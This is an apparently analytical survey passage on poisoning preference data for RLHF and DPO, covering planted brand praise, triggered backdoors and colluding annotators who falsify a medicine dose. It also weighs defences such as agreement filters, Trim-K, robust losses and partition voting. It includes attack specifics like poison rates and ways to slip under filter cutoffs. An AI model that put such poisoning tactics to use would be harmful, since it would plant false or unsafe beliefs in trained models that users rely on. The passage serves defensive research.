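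Researchers added 2,000 poisoned pairs to HH-RLHF, equal to 4.6% of its size, and 3,500 to the Reddit dataset SHP, equal to 1.0%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall. The attack counted as successful if at least 10% of the final chatbot's answers contained the wanted mention, and it succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. When praise was the goal on HH-RLHF, the chatbot praised each of the six targets in at least 99% of its answers.

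Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that this poison would be difficult to detect because its text closely resembles that of the honest replies, but they did not run a detector. They reported how often clean and poisoned reward models agreed with the labels on each kind of pair in held-out data. We can use those figures to calculate what a model-agreement filter would keep if it deleted every pair whose label contradicted the reward model. The last column weights the three kinds of poisoned pair by how many of each the researchers added.

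| Dataset | Reward model used as the filter | Honest pairs kept | Poisoned pairs kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Trained on clean data | 72% | 52% |
| HH-RLHF | Trained on poisoned data | 72% | 84% |
| SHP | Trained on clean data | 73% | 61% |
| SHP | Trained on poisoned data | 73% | 85% |

Filtering with a reward model trained on the poisoned data would thus have made matters slightly worse. The poison would have grown from 4.6% to 5.3% of the honest data on HH-RLHF and from 1.0% to 1.2% on SHP, and the developer would have discarded more than a quarter of the honest pairs. Scoring held-out pairs does not avoid the problem, because these reward models had not been trained on the pairs they scored.

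The clean reward models would have helped only modestly, reducing the poison to 3.3% and 0.8% of the honest data. These were small models with about 72% accuracy. A stronger one would presumably reject fewer honest pairs, but it might not reject much more of the poison, because many of the poisoned labels are arguably correct. A good answer that happens to praise Coca-Cola may well be better than an answer people had rejected. On SHP, the clean reward model agreed with 80% of the labels of that kind.

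Another example is one of the attacks in *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). A language model lightly rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of HH-RLHF to mention a company or political subject, and an ordinary sentence at the end of the prompt was the trigger. A separate reward model scored the answers mentioning Tesla 59.5 on average, compared with 60.6 for the originals and 55.3 for the rejected answers. A filter based on that model would have accepted the typical poisoned label.

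Their second attack was meant to damage one quality, such as helpfulness, without affecting the others. It reversed 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer on several qualities, giving priority to pairs whose answers had similar overall scores. In the helpfulness version, the two answers' overall scores averaged 14.35 and 14.15, while their helpfulness scores averaged 4.34 and 2.43. A filter that checked only overall quality would therefore find little difference between the answers.

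Vulnerability varied widely between models. Fu and colleagues trained 21 of them with DPO and measured how much more often each mentioned the planted subject when the trigger was present. The average increase was 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b and 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably safer, although the increase was only 12 points for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 67 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The language models in these preference experiments all have about 14 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's largest models.

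### How much poison an attack needs

The share of poisoned data in these experiments ranges from 0.3% to 25%, mainly because the attackers had different goals. Wu and colleagues changed the score of one answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that an attacker might need to poison 25% of the data to make a model harmful in general, without a trigger. They consider poisoning that much impractical.

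The training method also affects how much poison an attack needs. Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and then labels the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs cut a reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 42.5%. But the chatbot trained with the reward model became reliably harmful only at about 5% poison. In this second stage of training, the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker no longer controls either. DPO has no second stage, which may be why a well-chosen 0.5% was enough in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments.

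Limiting the attack to one topic reduced the amount of poisoned data it needed. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only prompts about murder, the backdoor worked at a poisoning rate of 3%, though it spread little to other harmful topics. The general attack also worked at 3% after a second pass of reinforcement learning.

Using less poison can make an attack less precise before making it weaker. When Baumgärtner and colleagues halved the number of poisoned pairs in HH-RLHF, the reward model still preferred the wanted reply to people's original choice 86% of the time, down from 88%. But it preferred the original choice to a contrast reply only 21% of the time, down from 79%, so it had largely stopped distinguishing praise from criticism.

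A calculation shows why one attack may need a fixed share of the dataset while another needs only a fixed number of labels. Suppose 100 honest pairs favor the same answer to a question, and a reward model learns whichever answer wins more pairs. An attacker needs 101 new pairs to change the result but only 51 flipped labels, because each flip removes an honest label and adds a false one.

If the developer doubles the number of pairs on every question, the attacker needs 201 additions or 101 flips, and the required share of the dataset hardly changes. If the developer instead adds pairs only on other questions, 51 flips are still enough, which is 0.51% of a dataset of 10,000 pairs but only 0.005% of one with a million. An attack on a model's general behaviour resembles the first case because honest pairs throughout the dataset counteract it, while an attack on the safe dose of one medicine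 resembles the second. Real reward models also generalise from one question to another, which can raise or lower these numbers.

Collecting more data therefore protects a particular answer only if the new data include honest judgments about it. The attack may even be harder to detect in a larger dataset, because the same 51 false labels have less effect on any overall measure of quality.

### No separate annotators

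Wu, Wang, Pathmanathan and their colleagues tested filters that judge each pair by its text or by how well a model fits it. None of these studies simulated accounts with a record of past judgments, so a panel-agreement or self-consistency filter would have had no data to work with. Rando and Tramèr describe their attacker as an annotator, but they simulated the attack by altering a subset of existing pairs. They also assumed that the developer did not check for malicious labels.

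The available data help explain this. Five of the six preference studies used HH-RLHF in at least some experiments. Rando and Tramèr note that a single annotator wrote each prompt in that dataset and ranked the two answers. Researchers therefore cannot calculate panel agreement without collecting new judgments or simulating the missing panel members. If they simulated them, the result would depend on how often the simulated honest members made the same mistakes.

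These tests also lack a known set of honest corrections. Harmful answers increased after RankPoison's loss filter was applied, so the filter may have deleted something valuable, but nobody had marked in advance which labels were correct but unpopular. No published experiment appears to have combined separate colluding annotators, a consistency filter and a known set of honest corrections.

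## When do filters remove honest corrections?

Filters are most likely to remove an honest correction when few annotators know the relevant fact. This happens on rare and specialised topics, and after a false answer has become widely accepted. Nobody appears to have counted how many honest corrections filters remove from preference data. Studies of other labelling tasks have measured parts of the problem, and some of them support using filters.

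### Four people who could be the outlier

In the medicine example, nine annotators score 2 in favour of eight tablets and the tenth scores −3. The tenth could be any of four people.

| Who gave the −3 | Reason for the score | Evidence that would point to this person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A correct expert | Knows that the limit is four tablets | A reference work, or a good record on medical questions with known answers |
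| Someone with different values | Thinks a chatbot should always favour caution, whatever the exact limit | The same leaning on other pairs, shared by people with a similar outlook |
| Someone who read the instructions differently | Took "better" to mean "shorter" | The written instructions and the annotator's own explanation |
| Someone who made a mistake | Clicked the wrong end of the scale | A different answer when the question comes up again |

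All four ratings are five points from the others, so these people get the same disagreement score, and the HelpSteer panel rule would discard any of their ratings. But a developer should let the expert overrule the majority, keep the value judgment as a minority view, clarify the instructions for the person who misread them, and delete only the mistake.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise when unwanted variation obscures the true label, and as signal when people must draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. An expert's correction fits neither description well, because there is a true label but the majority is obscuring it.

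Inattention may explain only a minority of disagreements. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators judged whether existing fact-checking notes applied to new posts, and they disagreed on 48 of 186 pairs. Reading or attention errors caused 13 of the disagreements, different views on whether the post made a factual claim caused 14, and ambiguity or differences in interpretation and background knowledge caused the other 21.

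Explanations can help separate mistakes from reasonable differences. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators gave a reason for every label and, at least a month later, judged all the reasons without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own reasons for it.

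By this standard, 14.7% of the 878 labels were errors. Of the 100 labels with the least support from the four annotators, 42 were errors. Low support was therefore a useful warning, but a filter that deleted those 100 labels would also have removed 58 that the annotators who chose them still defended. Methods that flagged labels a model had trouble learning found only 18 to 24 errors in their top 100, while counting how many other annotators accepted the reasons for a label found 47.

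The test sentences were items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so errors may make up a larger share of the outliers in ordinary data. The procedure also depends on honest annotators, because an attacker would approve the false label again.

It can be hard to separate experts' knowledge from their values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a reliability scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40, and it was lowest on responses about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that one psychiatrist put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A filter that removed the psychiatrist furthest from the other two would have removed a coherent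 clinical view.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examined disagreement in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It selected pairs where annotators preferred different answers, leaving out those where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 pairs include some that the published version of the dataset leaves out because of high disagreement.

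They then read samples by hand and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, and a pair could have more than one cause. Length was the most common cause, a factor in 38% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting, taste in creative writing and unclear prompts were also common. In MultiPref, annotators often disagreed about how a chatbot should refuse a request.

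Honest factual corrections would mostly fall into the category for hallucinations and other errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently. That category covered 14% of contested pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. These are rough figures from small samples. They do not measure how often the dissenter was the one who spotted the error, and they exclude errors the whole panel missed.

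The researchers next trained reward models on the majority labels and measured how confidently the models preferred one option in new pairs. They also measured how often a language model judge chose a winner.

| Type of pair | Reward model's confidence, MultiPref | Reward model's confidence, HelpSteer2 | Judge declared a winner, MultiPref | Judge declared a winner, HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
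| Annotators agreed | 0.79 | 0.75 | 73% | 65% |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.80 | 0.72 | 74% | 57% |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers | 0.82 | 0.73 | 76% | 65% |

The reward models were about as confident on pairs people disagreed about as on pairs they agreed about. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a score gap of 1.4, so a label preferring the other answer would have a gap of −1.4. A reward-gap filter could remove that label without any sign that people had disagreed about the pair.

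Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's lowered the models' confidence equally on contested and agreed pairs. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer were better at telling the two types apart. They scored up to 0.65 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, while ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5. This could help a developer find disputes worth reviewing, but if colluders filled a panel, its labels would show no disagreement.

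### One expert against four annotators

Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time prefers the answer with four tablets, while four annotators who are each right 60% of the time prefer the one with eight. Assume that both answers were equally likely to be correct before anyone voted, that each person is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, and that all five err independently.

Each vote then multiplies the odds by the voter's chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, as in the analysis of expert votes in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). The odds that the expert is right are

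(0.95/0.05) / (0.60/0.40)⁴ = 19 / 5.06 = 3.75 to 1, or 79%.

Now suppose the four act as one source, perhaps because they all copied the same website. Their votes then count only once:

19 / 1.5 = 12.7 to 1, or 93%.

A majority vote picks eight tablets in both cases. It would take eight independent annotators of this quality to outweigh the expert.

Independence matters more when the annotators are more accurate. If each of the four is right 80% of the time, the expert has a 7% chance of being right if their errors are independent, but an 83% chance if they always give the same answer.

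Real groups fall in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and estimated that they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three models with higher accuracy, from different companies, shared their errors even more and were together worth about 1.4 independent judges. These figures summarise how correlated the errors were, so they can't simply replace the number of voters in the calculation above.

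Possible collusion weakens the majority's evidence further, because colluders are right less than 60% of the time on the topic they attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the four are colluders who always choose the false answer, and a 90% chance that they are honest, independent and right 60% of the time. If the correct limit is four tablets, the chance that all four vote for eight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4⁴ = 0.123. If the limit is eight, it is 0.9 × 0.6⁴ = 0.117. These chances are almost equal, so the four votes are almost no evidence about the dose, and the odds that the expert is right rise to 20 to 1.

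This assumes that the developer knows who the expert is. Suppose instead that the dissenter has only a 5% chance of being such an expert and, if not an expert, is right 60% of the time, like the other four. If those four are honest and independent, the dissenter is right only 24% of the time. The dissenter would need more than a 67% chance of being an expert to be more likely to be right than the majority.

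Crowd workers' claims of expertise may not be a reliable sign of accuracy. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers who called themselves English-language experts were 68.5% accurate at judging whether "they" meant one person or several, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students recruited for their knowledge of English reached 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform's description of expertise was unclear.

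### When a minority was right

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The majority often says yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this usually also know that others get it wrong. Drazen Prelec and colleagues therefore proposed asking people both to vote and to predict how others will vote, then picking the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Colluders could exploit this method by voting for a false answer while predicting that few others would.

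A minority of language models has also been correct where the majority was wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 14 models to check feedback on students' faulty programs. Human experts had marked each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Majority voting caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models judged it invalid caught 30.9%, so some of the outvoted judgments were correct.

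Most of the feedback that the four-vote rule rejected was valid. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, and the rule accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, so out of 1,000 pieces it would reject about 42 valid ones and 23 invalid ones. The best threshold also came from the experts' marks, which a developer cleaning new data would not have.

*Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) notes that non-experts often outvote the few experts on specialist questions, and that most methods of combining answers make this worse by strengthening the majority. One response is to look for people who agree with each other across several questions, since experts give the same correct answers while non-experts' answers vary. Colluders would also agree across questions, so this method could mistake them for experts.

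### What cleaning removes

Experts and crowd workers sometimes reach opposite verdicts. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. On such pairs, a majority rule applied to a panel of three crowd workers and two experts would discard the experts' view.

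Jha could not tell whether the crowd or the experts were right, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs. The result still matters for filters that use a language model as judge, because when the groups' majority labels differed, one such judge matched the crowd 46% of the time and the experts 34%. Two other judges also matched the crowd more often. Switching from crowd labels to expert labels did not change the ranking of the six chatbots in the dataset, so a check of overall results would not have revealed the difference between the groups' labels.

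A reward model trained on the general population can also disagree with minority groups. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) found that a general reward model disagreed with between a third and a half of the preference labels from particular groups. The researchers kept only those labels for training because they reflected what was distinctive about each group. A model-agreement filter would remove those labels and keep the rest.

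Recruiting more people from a group may not solve this. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, models' judgments remained far from those of one demographic group even though it was the largest in the annotator pool.

Even rules that ignore the content of a label can affect some people more than others:

- **Small groups.** To get reliable averages, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) excluded demographic categories with too few annotators. The rule removed non-binary people, Hispanic or Latino people, people who had not finished high school, and everyone aged 70 or over.
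- **Occasional contributors.** *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) examined the common practice of dropping users with little activity from the data behind recommendation systems. On Yelp data, a minimum of five interactions removed 86% of users but only 42% of interactions. A minimum number of judgments per annotator could similarly exclude specialists who answer only a few questions in their field.

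Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure does not measure how many of those flips removed a correct judgment.

Average accuracy can hide the loss of whole classes of data. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested ways of shrinking image training sets, including one that keeps the images a model is least certain about. When that method kept 10% of a dataset with 100 classes, it removed some classes completely, though its average accuracy was among the best. The harder classes tended to lose the most images. In preference data, the equivalent loss might be every pair about one medicine.

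### Rare, specialised and late corrections

A correction on a rare topic has few other labels to support it. If only three pairs in a dataset concern a medicine, two mistaken labels put the correct one in the minority. A reward model also has few examples to learn from on that topic, so it may score answers on general features such as confident prose.

On a specialised topic, random assignment separates experts just as it does colluders. Suppose 2% of annotators know the correct dose and a developer draws panels of five at random. About 9.6% of panels would include at least one of these experts, but 96% of those panels would include only one. Fewer than one panel in 10,000 would include three or more. Colluders have an advantage because they can agree to look for the same pairs, while experts don't usually coordinate.

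A filter that checks new data against old data can remove honest corrections when the correct answer changes. Suppose a dataset has 40 labels favouring a limit of eight tablets when a safety agency lowers the limit to four. Ten new labels arrive each week, eight of them correct. If the developer keeps every label, the correct ones outnumber the false ones by 56 to 54 after seven weeks. If a filter removes labels that disagree with the existing majority, it deletes the eight correct labels each week, and after seven weeks the dataset has 54 false labels and no correct ones. Attackers could create the same situation by submitting their labels first.

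### The case for removing outliers

When the developer knows nothing about the dissenters, deleting their labels is often the better choice. If 1,000 people each disagreed with four honest, independent annotators, the 5% chance of expertise assumed earlier implies that about 240 would be right and 760 wrong. Keeping all their labels would therefore add about three errors for every correction preserved.

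Crowds also do well on questions that ordinary readers can judge. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert labelled 120 TikTok items for hostility to immigrants without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with 96.3% of the crowd's unanimous labels and 71.8% of its split ones. Experts make mistakes too. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) compared a crowd with experts who had labelled relations in medical texts, and some of the experts' labels appeared to be simply wrong.

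Removing suspicious pairs can also improve a reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked inside a reward model for features linked to safe and unsafe behaviour, then dropped a small set of pairs whose chosen answers looked least safe compared with the rejected ones. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs scored higher on a safety test. They did not measure whether the dropped pairs included honest corrections.

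Keeping every label would also help small groups of colluders. They rarely hold a majority on randomly assigned panels, so a majority vote excludes nearly all their labels unless honest annotators make the same error. If the developer instead trains on every label separately, colluders who make up 5% of annotators supply 5% of the training labels, although honest labels on the same pairs would usually outnumber theirs.

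## Can a training method resist collusion without trusted labels?

A training method can limit what a small group of colluders achieves, but only by assuming something that can't be confirmed from the labels, such as a maximum number of false labels. Once colluders have as much weight on a topic as the honest annotators, no method can reliably tell from the labels alone which group is right. The choice of method still matters because some methods reduce the effect of false labels that agree with one another, while others increase it.

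### When the labels fit two opposite truths

The example of ten medicine labels with two possible histories showed this problem on a single pair. The problem also arises across a whole topic if colluders supply half of the labels and imitate both the beliefs and the occasional mistakes of an honest group that believes the opposite. Let A be the pattern of labels that honest people produce when the limit is four tablets, and B the pattern they produce when it is eight.

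Whichever limit is correct, the honest half produces one of the patterns, A or B, and the colluders imitate the other. The dataset is an even mixture of A and B in both cases, so any training method is equally likely to end up with "four" in both. A method that chooses four 90% of the time is right 90% of the time if four is correct and 10% of the time if it isn't. No method can do better than 50% in both cases.

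As with majority votes, colluders need fewer than half of the labels when honest people disagree. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) prove that an attacker can make data from one source look exactly like data from another. On average, the attacker has to change a share of the samples equal to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources.

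For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs concern the dose, and honest annotators label 80% of them correctly. Changing 60 labels turns an 80-to-20 majority for four into an 80-to-20 majority for eight. Changing just 30 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset, produces an even split, which an attacker could also have produced from the opposite majority.

The argument fails if any of its assumptions is false. There may be too few colluders to match the honest group, or they may not know honest annotators' habits well enough to copy them. Pretraining may already have made the model favor the correct dose, so the two cases are not equally likely to begin with. The developer may also have evidence besides the labels.

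### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that at most K labels have been flipped. Its method, Trim-K Robust-DPO, removes the K pairs whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped, without trying to find the labels that actually were.

The developer can calculate that effect before training if the model is log-linear, meaning that it scores each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features. Let v be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, β a constant that DPO uses for scaling, and p the probability that the model currently gives to the label. The pair's gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

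−β(1 − p)v with the original label, and βpv with the flipped one.

The difference is βv for every value of p. In the example of ten medicine labels, each of the nine majority labels pushed with strength 0.1, and the pharmacist's label pushed the other way with strength 0.9. Flipping any one of the ten would change the total push by 1 at every stage of training. An earlier paper by the same team, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved this property and used it to choose damaging flips.

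Each pair's impact score is therefore

s = β × (length of v).

Reversing a label reverses the direction of v but not its length, so a pair gets the same score whether its label is true or false. Trim-K removes the K highest-scoring pairs and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting gradient can be from the one that clean data would give:

error ≤ (error from discarding correct labels) + K × s* / (N − K),

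where N is the number of pairs and s* is the highest score that remains after trimming. Discarding correct labels causes some error even when nobody attacks. The other term is the most that K flips among the remaining pairs can add.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, K is 1,000, the top 1,000 scores average 1.2, and the next score is 0.8. Without a defence, 1,000 flips can shift the gradient by up to 1,000 × 1.2 / 10,000 = 0.12. After trimming, they can shift it by at most 1,000 × 0.8 / 9,000 = 0.089. Trimming therefore improves the worst case only if discarding correct labels shifts the gradient by less than 0.031, and the paper's general formula allows that shift to reach 0.2. A guarantee calculated from the scores alone is never tighter than the 0.12 limit for undefended DPO. Trimming helps when the model would have learned much the same things from the discarded pairs as from the rest.

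Soft-Trim-K lowers the weight of high-scoring pairs instead of removing them. The pair with rank r among the top K gets the weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), so a larger τ reduces the weights less. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair gets a weight of 0.09, the pair at rank 24,000 gets 0.30, and a pair just inside the cutoff gets almost 1.

### How trimming performed

Yang and colleagues trained a log-linear model on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They compared its choices among 100 candidate answers with those of a model trained on clean labels. The table gives the difference as a KL divergence, which is 0 when the two models behave identically. Some versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

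| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

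In the no-attack column, the developer knows that K is 0, so Trim-K removes nothing. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, Trim-K removed every false label. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing those pairs, and trimming the same number from clean data had the same effect.

The targeted attack chose flips that together pushed the model toward the opposite of what clean data would have taught it. Trim-K alone did worse than no defence against this attack. It removed 48,000 pairs, but only 20,232 of them had false labels, which was 42% of all the flipped pairs. The other 27,768 were correct, so the share of false labels fell only from 30% to 25%. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130 on its own. Adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118.

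Against smaller attacks, the defences often performed worse than no defence. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets. With 5% of labels flipped, the versions with a penalty were about two to two and a half times as far from the clean model as undefended DPO.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to a full language model, because its features change during training and flipping a label no longer has a fixed effect. In a preliminary test with a small neural network and 30% of labels flipped, the penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.141. Adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.115, and recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced it further to 0.106.

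### What trimming does to honest corrections

Trim-K does not score labels higher for agreeing with each other. If nine colluders and a pharmacist judge the same pair of answers, all ten labels get the same score, so Trim-K normally keeps or removes them together. Unlike the reward-gap filter, it would not favor the 60 poisoned pairs in the earlier example over the 40 honest ones. But if it kept all 100, the colluders would still have their majority.

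Trim-K can still discard honest corrections, because a pair scores highly when its two answers have very different features. A correction that favours a short, plain answer over a long, polished one could easily be such a pair. In the test with random flips, only about 30% of the labels it removed were false, the same share as in the whole dataset. The other 70%, about 33,600 labels, were correct.

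Colluders could also stay below the cutoff by choosing pairs whose answers are nearly identical except for the dose. Each label would then have little effect on the model as a whole, but the attackers only want to change the dose.

The developer must also supply K. The guarantee fails if K is lower than the true number of flips, and setting K too high discards more correct labels. Yang and colleagues tested whether a developer could choose K by finding which value kept the model closest to one trained on clean data, a comparison that is impossible in practice. They flipped 20% of the labels. The best K was zero in 16 of 18 runs without the penalty, and 32% of the data in 15 of 18 runs with it. So even a K that works well is a poor guide to how many labels an attacker flipped.

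Knowing the exact number of false labels would not be enough to stop a topic-specific attack. If 60 of 10,000 labels were false, Trim-K would remove the 60 highest-scoring pairs in the dataset, but those might not include any about the medicine.

### Losses designed for noisy labels

Other methods keep every pair but change the loss. Noise-corrected DPO, also known as rDPO, assumes that each label had the same independent chance ε of being flipped. If L is the loss for a label and L′ the loss for the opposite label, it trains on

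((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

Under random flips, this averages out to the loss on clean labels. With ε = 0.3, each label counts as 1.75 votes for its own answer and −0.75 for the other. On the 60 poisoned pairs and 40 honest ones, the false answer gets 60 × 1.75 − 40 × 0.75 = 75 votes, and the correct answer gets 40 × 1.75 − 60 × 0.75 = 25. The method turns a 60% majority for eight tablets into a 75% majority because it assumes random mistakes made the true majority look smaller than it was.

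Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model fits poorly. At the setting Yang and colleagues used, it maximises the average probability the model gives to the labels. If p is the probability of preferring eight tablets, the sum of these probabilities on this topic is 60p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 20p, which is highest when p is 1. The model therefore learns to always prefer the answer favoured by a narrow majority of labels, as with the reward-gap filter.

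KLDPO instead gives poorly fitted pairs up to ten times their usual influence. This would help the 40 honest pairs, but it would equally help 40 poisoned pairs opposed by 60 honest ones. WDPO penalises the model's sensitivity to small changes in the data.

Yang and colleagues tested all four methods under the same attacks:

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
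| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Noise-corrected DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, even though the researchers gave it the true share of flipped labels. WDPO and KLDPO beat both versions of Trim-K on the targeted attack. But WDPO and KLDPO were almost as far from the clean model without an attack as with one, so they are stable but not accurate.

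Fu and colleagues also found little benefit from noise correction. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF data with a hidden trigger meant to make answers worse. The trigger lowered quality scores by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with noise-corrected DPO. With IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting, the drop was 22.7 points. However, without the trigger, the IPO-trained model's helpfulness differed from a clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

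*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats false labels as rare outliers. It gives each preference pair its own correction term and penalises the total size of the corrections, so that only a few should be nonzero. The paper reports that this method outperformed standard training on every task tested, and outperformed DPO when labels were flipped at random.

In a simple version of this idea, the penalty caps how strongly each label can push the model. With a cap of 0.5, the pharmacist's push in the ten-label medicine example falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the fitted preference for eight tablets rises from 90% to 94%. With 60 poisoned pairs and 40 honest ones, that preference rises from 60% to 67%. The cap helps when the poisoned labels are the outliers, but in these examples it weakens the correction because the honest labels are the outliers.

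*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flipped label depend on the pair being compared, rather than assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. This is closer to collusion, which affects only some topics. But a developer without outside evidence can only estimate those chances from the labels, and when the labels are split evenly between two coherent groups, they can't show which group is wrong.

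Some methods protect groups rather than individual labels. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines protection against changes in labels, in prompts and in the mix of groups. To protect against changes in the mix, training gives extra weight to whichever group the model serves worst, up to a set limit. With a limit of ten percentage points, a group that supplies 5% of the data can count for 15%. That could protect a small group of pharmacists, but it could also triple the weight of colluders who registered as a separate group.

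### Voting between separately trained models

Another approach limits each annotator's influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates each annotator's preferences separately, then takes the median of each component. If colluders make up less than half of the annotators, they can't push that median beyond the range of the honest estimates, however much they exaggerate. They can still move it within that range, which may be enough if honest annotators disagree. Like hidden repeats, the method also needs more labels from each annotator than a large, short-term workforce may supply.

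Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, pool the data into groups, train one model on each group and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each training example to a group using only the example itself, so a poisoned example can affect only one model. If the winner gets a votes and the runner-up gets b, the result is certain to survive

(a − b)/2 corrupted groups, rounded down,

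or (a − b − 1)/2 if a tie would go to the runner-up.

Suppose a developer applies this to preference data by dividing annotators into nine groups and training a reward model on each. Seven models prefer the answer with four tablets and two prefer the one with eight. The formula gives (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5, so the result can withstand two corrupted groups. If two of the seven models switched sides, the vote would be 5 to 4, but a third switch would make it 4 to 5. Attackers gain no extra votes by making their labels perfectly consistent.

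This certificate holds only if an attacker's accounts are confined to a few groups. If one person controls nine accounts and the developer assigns each to a random group, they will land in about six different groups on average, and in two or fewer only about once in 21,000 tries. One account may not be enough to change a group's model, but the certificate is valid only if it allows for that possibility. The developer should therefore put all accounts that one person probably controls in the same group. Accounts from the same outsourcing firm may also belong together, since one corrupt manager could influence them all. If the developer misses a connection and the attackers reach three groups, the 7-to-2 certificate no longer applies.

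The certificate shows only that the attack has not changed the result that clean data would have given, and that result may itself be wrong. If honest annotators in seven groups preferred eight tablets because the answer sounded more confident, the same certificate would apply to the wrong dose, and pharmacists in two groups could not change that result either.

Levine and Feizi tested their method on image classifiers, not preference data, and its strength depended heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the classifications of at least half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects, the number was nine. When attackers could only flip labels, a version that let every model use all the images without their labels raised the guarantee to more than 600 flipped labels on MNIST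 and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool a model trained on clean data. Other versions train on random subsets that may overlap, and their guarantees hold only with high probability.

### Rare topics and the "lethal dose"

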